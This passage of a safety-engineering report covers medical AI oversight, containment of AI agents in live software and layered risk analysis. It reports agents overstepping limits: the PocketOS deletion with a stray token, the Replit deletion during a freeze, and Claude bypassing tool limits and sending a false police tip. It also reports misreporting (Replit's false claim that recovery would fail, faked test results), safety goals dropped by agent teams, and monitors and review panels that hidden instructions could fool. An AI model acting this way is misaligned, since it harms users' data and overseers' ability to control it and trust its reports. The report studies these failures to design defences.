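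Utah has set its own limits in the Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The agreement lasts 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal, so the company can't add a stronger drug without written approval. Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's output. The agreement states that it is not an endorsement.

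### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

The 70 per cent catch rate in the invented case might be too high. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment.

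This difference is an average over all six cases. If the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the loss on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 per cent of the physicians consulted the AI, so those who read the bad advice may have lost more. The course did not fully protect the physicians, but as Sánchez notes, the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course.

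A change to the interface seems more promising. In a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), the same team gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

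Qazi and colleagues tested the two additions together, so nobody knows which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped because it directed attention to particular cases. But if all the models had learned the same outdated guideline, the light would be green when the advice was wrong.

Both trials made the AI wrong half the time, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, studied an assistant whose errors were not planted. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant produced suggestions in all of them, but the doctors saw the suggestions in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8 per cent of the consultations where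 they could see its suggestions and in 38.8 per cent where they couldn't.

The hidden suggestions help separate errors the AI caused from those doctors would have made anyway, since difficult cases often mislead both doctors and software. The 17-point gap was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Across all cases, the assistant helped doctors include the correct diagnosis in their top three, which they did in 74.6 per cent of consultations with it and 62.3 per cent without it. The unaided doctors were not allowed to look anything up, though they could in a real clinic. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

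Inexperienced people seem to be at greater risk from AI errors. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both overall and among students. In an older study that Sánchez reviews, wrong suggestions cut even very experienced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms from 82 to 46 per cent.

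Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in the trials, so clinicians will see fewer wrong suggestions, but they won't necessarily catch a larger share of them. Like the reactor's operators, clinicians may stop checking advice that is usually good, and the remaining errors are likely to be the plausible ones.

### Skill after exposure to AI

Hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch the AI's errors, or to take over when it fails, need those clinicians to stay good at the task. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues raised doubts about whether they do. It covered four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopy, and compared procedures done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) reports that the 19 endoscopists found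 at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after.

Critics have plausible alternative explanations. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of advanced adenomas did not fall.

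In a reply printed alongside *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), Budzyń and two co-authors call their own work hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials. They add that if doctors who use AI get worse without it, the unassisted group in a trial may perform below its old standard, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit.

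Van de Sande and colleagues see the change more as a reallocation than a loss, with doctors practising one part of the task less and giving more attention to others. They consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or misleading. They propose scheduling regular work or simulation with the AI off and auditing performance with and without it separately. This serves the same purpose as keeping the reactor's old controller in running order. However, reliably detecting a fall from 28 to 22 per cent takes roughly 800 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, so the audit can reveal a problem in a department long before it can identify one in an individual doctor.

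### When human approval is a real safeguard

A signature doesn't show that the reviewer checked the AI's output. Whether approval stops errors depends on how much time the reviewer has, whether they have information independent of the AI and the authority to refuse, and how many cases they must review.

Time is the easiest to check. If the hospital's reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of the 9,920 orders that pass the limits, the work takes 83 hours. A reviewer can notice a strange dose in 30 seconds but can't read the patient's kidney results and recent notes. If most approvals in the logs took three seconds, the hospital should assess the risk as if there were no review.

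Reviewers need information from outside the AI's summary, because with the summary alone they can check little more than its consistency. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers of such notes can often compare the draft with a conversation they took part in. Even so, the review warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because nothing on the page looks wrong. For a drug order, the reviewer could see the patient's diagnosis, weight and laboratory results first and choose a dose before seeing the AI's draft. This takes longer, so it suits dangerous drugs better than routine ones.

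A second person who checks the first reviewer's conclusion is less independent than they seem. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

Reviewers must also be able to reject a draft without extra work or penalty. If rejecting a draft requires a written explanation and accepting it takes one click, tired staff will accept more. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. A hospital can at least ask for a short reason for either decision when the drug is dangerous, and ensure that a junior pharmacist's refusal stands until someone senior has looked at the patient.

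Reducing the number of orders that pharmacists review may be the most useful change. Suppose a fixed rule selects 500 of the 9,920 orders because they involve dangerous drugs or frail patients, and these include 15 of the 20 remaining errors. Pharmacists spend five minutes on each order and catch 80 per cent of the errors, or 12. The other 9,420 orders go through unread, with 5 errors. Compared with a quick review of every order, 8 dangerous orders reach patients instead of 12, and the work takes 42 hours instead of 83. These figures are invented, and the plan fails if the rule selects the wrong orders. Still, reviewing a few cases carefully can be safer than reviewing all of them quickly. Much the same applies to people who approve the actions of AI agents in live software.

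Approval can also fail when people overrule correct advice. In a 2024 trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on difficult cases, while physicians who could consult it scored 76 per cent, about the same as those who couldn't. The trial did not establish why. To measure both kinds of failure, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that the hospital can count how often the AI led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it led them to correct a wrong one. Sánchez points out that how often clinicians reject the AI's advice is ambiguous on its own, because a rate near zero can mean blind trust or an excellent model.

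### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

The manufacturer may update the model after a hospital has put all this in place. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is slow for software that a company could retrain every few months. Congress created an alternative in December 2022, the *predetermined change control plan*, and the FDA published final guidance on its use for AI two years later. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

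A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, including the results the new version has to achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks. For an insulin controller, a plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the part that predicts glucose, provided that the new version causes no more time at low glucose than the old one on a fixed set of test data. The manufacturer can't use the plan to release a version that fails the test or to make a change the plan doesn't describe, such as using the controller for a new group of patients.

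This applies containment to the model's development by limiting how far the product can differ from the version the FDA reviewed, much as the reactor's limiter restricts the feed. It also suits models that need adjusting to local patients, and the spread of Epic's thresholds suggests many do.

The plan depends on its tests, and testing the model alone can miss a change in how people work with it. Suppose an update halves the order-drafting AI's dangerous errors from 100 to 50, but removes only errors that the fixed limits would have blocked anyway. The 20 subtle errors remain, and if reviewers catch 40 per cent of them, 12 still reach patients. If the AI's better record makes reviewers relax and catch only 20 per cent, 16 do. A manufacturer could detect this drop in vigilance by including clinicians in the test and planting errors for them to find, as Qazi and colleagues did.

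## Limiting the damage AI agents can do in operational software

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a connection to a database. Companies use agents to repair code, change server settings and update the records that staff work from. Suppose the owner of the hypothetical reactor has an agent tidy up its maintenance database, which holds 400,000 records for ten sites. The agent can't open a valve, but if it marks an overdue inspection of the trip's thermometer as done, no technician will check the thermometer.

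A large vessel takes minutes to heat up, but an agent working in software can finish making a mistake before anyone notices. However, data is easy to copy, so a company can often undo the mistake by restoring yesterday's copy. It can't reverse physical damage such as a cracked vessel this way.

### Calculating the blast radius

An agent's blast radius depends on what its credentials reach, how fast it can act, how long it runs before someone or something stops it, and how much of the damage nobody can undo. The first three give an upper bound:

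records altered ≤ the smaller of *R* and *r* × *k* × *t*.

Here *R* is the number of records the credentials can access, *r* is the number of commands a minute, *k* is the most records one command can change, and *t* is the number of minutes until the agent stops.

| Agent in the maintenance database | Time until it stops | Most records altered |
|---|---|---|
| 50 single-record changes a minute | 20 minutes | 1,000 |
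| 5,000 single-record changes a minute | 20 minutes | 100,000 |
| 5,000 single-record changes a minute, with an automatic cut-off | 1 minute | 5,000 |
| One command that deletes the database | Any | 400,000 |

The last row shows why rate limits can fail. Most of them count commands, but an agent can delete everything with one command. A better limiter would count records and refuse any command that changes more than 50. That works for commands sent to the database, but an agent can also ask the hosting company to delete the disk that stores the database, and that request doesn't pass through the limiter.

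The formula leaves out whether the damage is permanent. If the database logs the old values, staff may be able to reverse 100,000 bad edits in an afternoon, but they can't take back a payment or an email to a regulator.

### Environments, credentials and permissions

The first measure is to separate the test environment from the live one. The agent tests its changes on a copy of the database that has its own storage and accounts, so a wrong command damages only the copy. A password shared between the two environments can undo this separation, as it can with the networks in the reactor's plant.

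The second is to give the agent short-lived credentials for one task. The usual credential is a *token*, a string of characters that a program sends with each request to prove that it has permission. Anyone who finds a token can use it, so a token that never expires is dangerous in any file an agent can read. A token that works on one database for 15 minutes is of little use to someone who finds it the next day. Short-lived tokens don't protect against mistakes during the task, because the agent can still run a wrong command before the token expires.

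By default, the agent should also have no permission to delete records. An agent that tidies records has to read and edit them, but it can mark duplicates for a separate program to remove a week later. An edit that blanks every field does the same harm as a deletion, so the permission to edit needs a cap on the number of records that one command can change.

### Delayed deletion, backups and cells

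With delayed deletion, the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. The hosting company Railway waits 48 hours before erasing *volumes*, the virtual disks that hold customers' data. According to a reply in the support thread *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, the volume is frozen during this time and administrators receive an email with a link to restore it. The email also alerts them to the deletion, provided that the agent can't read the mailbox. But if an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening, a company that closes for the weekend will lose the data on Sunday evening, before anyone has opened the email.

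The delay also covers only one way of losing data. In another thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased tables with a command inside the database asked for the kind of recovery Railway performs for deleted volumes. Railway replied that the two situations were very different because its safeguards cover volume deletion.

Backups protect against both if they are kept in an account where neither the agent nor its owner's everyday login can delete them. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a case without AI in which Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund with $124 billion. The deletion also reached the fund's copies in other Google regions, but the fund recovered because it kept another backup with a different company.

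Backups have to last longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. Railway's *Backups* lists three schedules that keep daily copies for 6 days, weekly copies for 27 and monthly copies for 89. If the maintenance agent corrupts some records and nobody notices for ten days, every daily copy will contain the error. The newest clean weekly copy will be between 10 and 17 days old, so restoring it loses at least ten days of other people's work. If nobody notices for three months, no clean copy will be left.

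Another way to limit the loss is to divide the system into *cells*, independent copies of the service that each handle some of the customers or sites. If each of the company's ten sites has its own database and credentials, one command can delete 40,000 records instead of 400,000. The company then has to maintain ten databases, and company-wide totals take more work. The division is useless if the agent holds all ten sites' credentials at once, so it should get the credentials for the next site only after somebody has checked the previous one.

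### Small releases, cut-offs and approval

An agent may also propose a change that affects every record, such as a new rule for calculating inspection dates. The company can apply the rule to 1 per cent of the records (4,000) first, which is likely to expose common faults but may miss rare ones. If the rule gets 1 date in 100 wrong, about 40 of these records will be wrong, and a spot check should reveal the problem. If it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong, there is only about a one-in-three chance that the 4,000 records contain any errors.

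An automatic cut-off stops the agent when its behaviour crosses a threshold, for example 500 changes in ten minutes. This reduces *t* in the formula, but it doesn't help with a single destructive command unless the cut-off acts before the command runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a cut-off that uses a classifier to look for attempts by a model to break out of a test environment, or for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms matter less here than for a reactor trip, because pausing a clean-up of records causes almost no disruption.

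The last measure is to require a person to approve irreversible steps. The approval has to come through a channel the agent can't use, such as a prompt on someone's phone. A confirmation box that requires typing DELETE doesn't stop an agent, because the agent can type it too. Approval also works best when it is rare, for the same reasons as in hospitals, and the earlier measures help keep it rare by leaving few irreversible steps.

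### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. A coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives the fullest step-by-step account.

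| Step | Measure that would have stopped it or limited the loss |
|---|---|
| While working in the test environment, the agent runs into a credential mismatch and sets out to fix it by deleting a volume | Approval of irreversible steps |
| It searches for a token and finds one in an unrelated file, created for managing web domains | Short-lived credentials, with none stored on the machine |
| The token also works on the live system | Separate environments with separate tokens |
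| The token allows deletion | No delete permission by default |
| Railway's programming interface (API) deletes the volume at once and asks for no confirmation | Delayed deletion, or approval through another channel |
| The volume holds the whole live database | Cells, which would have limited the loss to some of the customers |
| The volume's backups disappear with it | Backups under another identity |

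The deletion took nine seconds and a single request, so none of a rate limit, a small first release or a cut-off that reacts to damage would have helped. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began reconstructing the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

PocketOS and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that nothing warned him a token for managing domains could delete volumes, and that every Railway token had full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including ones for a single project or environment, and that this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. The two accounts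 conflict less than they seem to, because Crane's main complaint is that nobody could restrict a token to certain operations, and Abdelwahab distinguishes most token types by how much they can reach, without mentioning what they can do there. Even without limits on operations, a token for the test environment alone would have protected the live database.

Railway's description of the deletion is less convincing. Its spokesperson told TechRepublic (*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*) that the agent had called a "legacy endpoint", an old part of the API without the 48-hour delay. But another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days earlier. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the delay applied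 only to the dashboard.

Abdelwahab says that PocketOS got all its data back, despite Crane's fears. He says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate disaster backups offsite. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Popular accounts of the nine-second deletion are therefore wrong that the database and its backups were permanently lost, although PocketOS spent more than a day not knowing whether any recovery was possible. In its changelog of 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the API now have the 48-hour delay too.

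When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands the user had not requested. This "confession" is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can write a plausible explanation of any record it is shown, but it does suggest that the rules were in the agent's instructions and did not stop it. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Warnings likewise rank low in the order of safety measures for machinery.

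### Replit and a swapped volume

A similar loss had occurred in July 2025 on Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a business community run by Jason Lemkin, during a freeze on changes. SaaStr says that the agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and that the preview and live versions of the app had shared a database, which no one at SaaStr had realised.

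PocketOS had a separate test environment but left a token within the agent's reach that gave access outside it, while SaaStr had no such separation. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that restoring the old data would not work, but he restored it by hand. An agent's report on damage it caused is therefore no basis for deciding whether to attempt a recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

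A later case involves no delete command. In the May 2026 forum post *AI agent replaced my data volume with empty one* (siriuswitje, 2026), a Railway customer reports that during recovery from an outage, Railway's own agent attached a new, empty volume to a database in place of the original, which held 433 MiB of data. Nobody seems to have confirmed this publicly, so it is better used as an illustration than as evidence. Abdelwahab had written a few weeks earlier that Railway's agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. Attaching a disk may not have counted as destructive, although for a running database it can have the same effect as a deletion. A list of forbidden commands will probably always miss some like this, which is a good reason to list the permitted ones instead.

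### What the incident collections can show

The largest collection of such cases is *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), from the data-security company Cyera. It draws on 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, taken from incident databases, the security press and online discussions. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group the records, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, 188 of which involved harm without an outside attacker. Cyera has a commercial interest in the subject because it has a product for controlling agents, which it promotes in a series that includes *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026).

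The collection is useful for showing what kinds of failure occur. Of the 137 incidents it classes as real-world damage, 65 involved deleted data or code, and another 23 involved errors that weren't visible at first, such as invented records or faked test results. Delayed deletion doesn't help with these hidden errors. The collection's totals are less reliable. The three main categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither 344 nor 188. The article also says that PocketOS lost some data permanently, which Railway contradicts. Halamish and Tokarev found a steep rise in incidents from December 2025, but nobody knows how many agents were running each month, so the rise could reflect wider use, more reporting or riskier behaviour.

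Two independent collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, cover the PocketOS case. The OECD's entry is *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The AI Incident Database also has an entry on Replit, *SaaStr*. Neither collection is much of a check on Cyera, which used both as sources. The AI Incident Database describes both the PocketOS and Replit cases as "reportedly" true, and the OECD entry carries a summary written by AI. Both collections are useful for finding cases, but they can't show how often agents cause damage, since companies can keep quiet about incidents that no customer notices.

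### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), released on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact, and that it has briefed the White House and notified each agency.

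IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description. Backups and delayed deletion can't undo this kind of action, because the tip is on someone else's system as soon as the agent submits it. The agent must have either no access to the real site or read-only access.

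Anthropic chose the first option for its tests, cutting live web access for internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This contains all four kinds of action during testing, whatever their cause, but makes the tests less realistic. It doesn't cover Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude, where some of the unintended actions took place. The shortened links show why a limit built into the agent's own tool is weaker than a block in the network, which applies to every tool.

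Engineers have to check that such a block exists. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases in which Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. One happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August, so the *t* in the formula can be months. A simple precaution is to try to reach an outside address from the test environment before every run and start the run only if the attempt fails.

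### Teams of agents

Companies increasingly run several agents together, so the limit on changes has to apply to the whole team. Nine agents that can each change 50 records a minute can alter 9,000 records in 20 minutes. Teams may also behave differently from single agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running the same model.

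In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Their goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, but the budget covered treatment for only 14. Software that met the cost goal would therefore miss at least half the cases. The experiment measured which goal the agents gave up.

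Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from tests of the same team on another task.

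Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that gain remains after controlling for these three behaviours.

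| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught | Gain left after allowing for testing, discovery and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both lead and specification | 32 points | 12 points |

One of the programmers served as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and authority to change any file. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious about its own part. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

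The explanation is plausible but not proven. Srinivasan and colleagues did not control which teams tested their software, so teams that tested may have been more careful in other ways. Another Claude model labelled the behaviours from the transcripts with access to each run's result, which could have influenced its labels. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the study's four authors work.

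Letting the lead agent change any file also conflicts with keeping permissions narrow, because the lead could then do more damage than any other agent on the team. In the maintenance database, the company could give the lead full authority in the test environment and, in the live one, only the power to stop the other agents.

### Several models certifying one change

If reviews within a team don't reliably help, a panel of different models might do better. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, June 2026) proposes that such a panel certify every change to a company's computing infrastructure. An agent writes down the change it is requesting, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and the evidence behind the request. Two to seven models, depending on the risk, examine the request in sealed environments from which they can't change anything. Each has a role, such as security auditor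 or backup reviewer, and some can veto the change. A separate program, the gate, checks their signed votes and is the only component that can carry out the change.

He and Yu tested the design on 500 synthetic scenarios, such as opening a database to the public internet or deleting the only usable backup. The table gives results for the 370 clearly safe or unsafe scenarios they had not used for calibration, each run five times. The last row comes from a simulation in which the reviewers' errors coincide completely.

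| Who checks the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel running a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| A panel of different models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| The mixed panel, with fully shared errors | 8.4% | 4.1% |

Suppose a company's agents propose 10,000 changes a year, 50 of them unsafe. The mixed panel would approve about one unsafe change every seven years, while agents that check their own work would approve nine a year. If the panel's members all made the same errors, it would approve about four a year. The panel would also reject about 300 good changes a year, which people would then have to review.

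The panel running a single model did slightly worse than an agent checking its own work, so extra reviewers add little if they make the same mistakes. But that panel used a small, fast model, while the mixed panel included two of the strongest available, so some of the difference may come from the quality of the models. The reviewers' roles also mattered, as reviewers who all had generic instructions approved 14.8 per cent of unsafe changes. The advantage of specialised roles partly reflects the choice of scenarios, which include dangerous changes to backups, because one of the reviewers specialises in backups. A hazard outside every reviewer's role would be a harder test.

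Different models can also make the same errors because they read the same information. If a monitoring system wrongly reports that a second backup exists, every reviewer may approve the deletion of the first. An attacker could also target the reviewers by hiding instructions in a log they all read. He and Yu acknowledge both dangers and do not claim to guarantee safety. They work for OpenKedge.io, whose framework the design extends, and they have not reported a trial on a live system. The 0.3 per cent is best read as the result for one set of artificial scenarios.

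For the maintenance database, a panel could be a reasonable extra check on unusual changes, since the median delay was only one to four seconds. The panel can't replace narrow credentials, because it works only if every change has to go through the gate. The PocketOS agent sent its request straight to Railway with a valid token, so a panel would not have received it.

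## Calculating the risk that remains

Every safeguard on the reactor can fail. A valve can stick, an operator can miss an alarm, and a technician can set the limiter to the wrong value. Before the owner decides whether the plant is safe enough, engineers estimate how often all the safeguards against a given accident would fail together. The process industries mostly use *layer of protection analysis* (LOPA) for this. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it with Dow and other companies in the 1990s (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

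### Multiplying the layers

LOPA deals with one accident at a time. The team estimates how often something starts the chain of events that leads to it, the *initiating event*. It then estimates how often each protection layer fails when it has to act, the layer's *probability of failure on demand*. The rest is multiplication:

accident frequency = *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *f* is the number of initiating events per year, and each *p* belongs to one layer. The formula holds only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event.

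For the reactor, the accident is a burst vessel. The initiating event is a dangerous excursion, in which the feed is too high for the cooling and the vessel would overheat without intervention. Three layers of protection can prevent the burst. An alarm prompts the operator to cut the feed, the trip closes the feed at 180 °C, and a relief valve opens by itself under pressure and vents the vessel. The alarm response fails 1 time in 10, and the trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. These figures are invented but typical. HSE usually assumes that an operator's response fails 1 time in 10, and accepts 1 in 100 only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms and training.

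The owner's target is at most 1 accident in 100,000 years.

| Arrangement | Excursions a year | Layers that count | Accidents a year | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 0.1 | Alarm, trip, relief valve | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| AI | 2 | Alarm, trip, relief valve | 2 in 100,000 | No |
| AI with an independent limiter that fails 1 time in 10 | 2 | Limiter, alarm, trip, relief valve | 2 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
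| The same, but the alarm uses the AI's processed temperature | 2 | Limiter, trip, relief valve | 2 in 100,000 | No |

The AI causes 20 times as many excursions because it makes its extra product by running closer to the limit. If it sets the feed every minute, it makes 525,600 decisions a year, so two excursions a year means that only about 1 decision in 260,000 leads to one. A test that found the model 99.99 per cent accurate, or wrong once in 10,000 decisions, would be far too coarse to confirm a rate that low.

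Some countries set numerical limits on the risk to people outside a plant, while the United States sets none and leaves the judgement to companies, according to Kenexis. *Applying the Latest Standard for Functional Safety* (Foord, Gulland and colleagues, 2004) gives a set of example targets, which allows a chance of about 3 in 1,000,000 a year of an accident that causes permanent injury or kills up to three people. The reactor's looser target would be hard to defend if people regularly worked beside the vessel.

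The target also has to cover every cause of the accident. Chambers, who reviewed many of these analyses for HSE, often found that plants had assessed only one cause, or had assessed several separately and designed for the worst. The paper's example is a petrol tank like the one that overflowed at Buncefield in England in December 2005, leading to a huge explosion. An overflow in the example has five possible causes, including a stuck level gauge and a ship that delivers too much fuel. If only the worst cause is counted, the tank needs an extra safety function that fails at most 1 time in 60, but with all five added together it needs one that fails at most 1 time in about 220. In the reactor, the target allows 10 accidents per million years, and the AI with its limiter accounts for 2 of them. Cooling failures, mistakes at startup and all other causes can together account for no more than 8.

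### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 sort safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). For a function that seldom has to act, the level depends on its average probability of failure on demand. For one that acts often or continuously, the level depends on its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Cuts accident frequency by a factor of | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
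|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

A safety integrity level (SIL) covers the whole function, so the reactor trip's level includes its thermometer, controller and valve. With a probability of failure on demand of exactly 0.01, the trip is at the top of SIL 1 and would have to be slightly more reliable to reach SIL 2.

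The owner could also have met the target by improving the trip from 0.01 to 0.001 instead of adding the limiter. But high SILs are expensive and rare, and a limiter that only has to work 9 times in 10 is much less demanding to build. On a fairly typical offshore gas platform that Foord and colleagues describe, 281 of 300 functions needed no SIL, 18 needed SIL 1 and one needed SIL 2. They advise treating a demand for SIL 3 or 4 as a sign that the plant relies too much on its safety system and may need redesigning.

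### Layers that fail together

The last row of the reactor table shows how easily a layer can stop reducing the calculated risk. Suppose the AI's software smooths the thermometer signal and fills in missing readings, and somebody connects the alarm to this processed value because it causes fewer false alarms. The error that makes the AI overfeed the vessel can then also stop the alarm from sounding. The alarm's probability of failure in that sequence is 1, so the frequency goes back up tenfold.

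Chambers treats the tank the same way. The alarm that reads the gauge gets no credit when a stuck gauge starts the overflow, but it gets its usual 0.1 when the operators have lined up the wrong tank. A layer's credit therefore applies only to a particular sequence, and engineers can't copy it from one line of the analysis to the next. The reactor's alarm needs a thermometer separate from the one the trip uses.

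Partial sharing is harder to see. The trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100, so if they are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But deposits that coat the trip's thermometer pocket can also block the inlet of the relief valve, and a note in IEC 61511 warns about plugging of this kind. If one-tenth of each layer's failures have such a shared cause, the probability that both fail is

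0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011,

about 11 times the independent figure. The AI with its limiter and a proper alarm would then cause about 2.2 accidents in 100,000 years and miss the target, although each layer is exactly as reliable as before.

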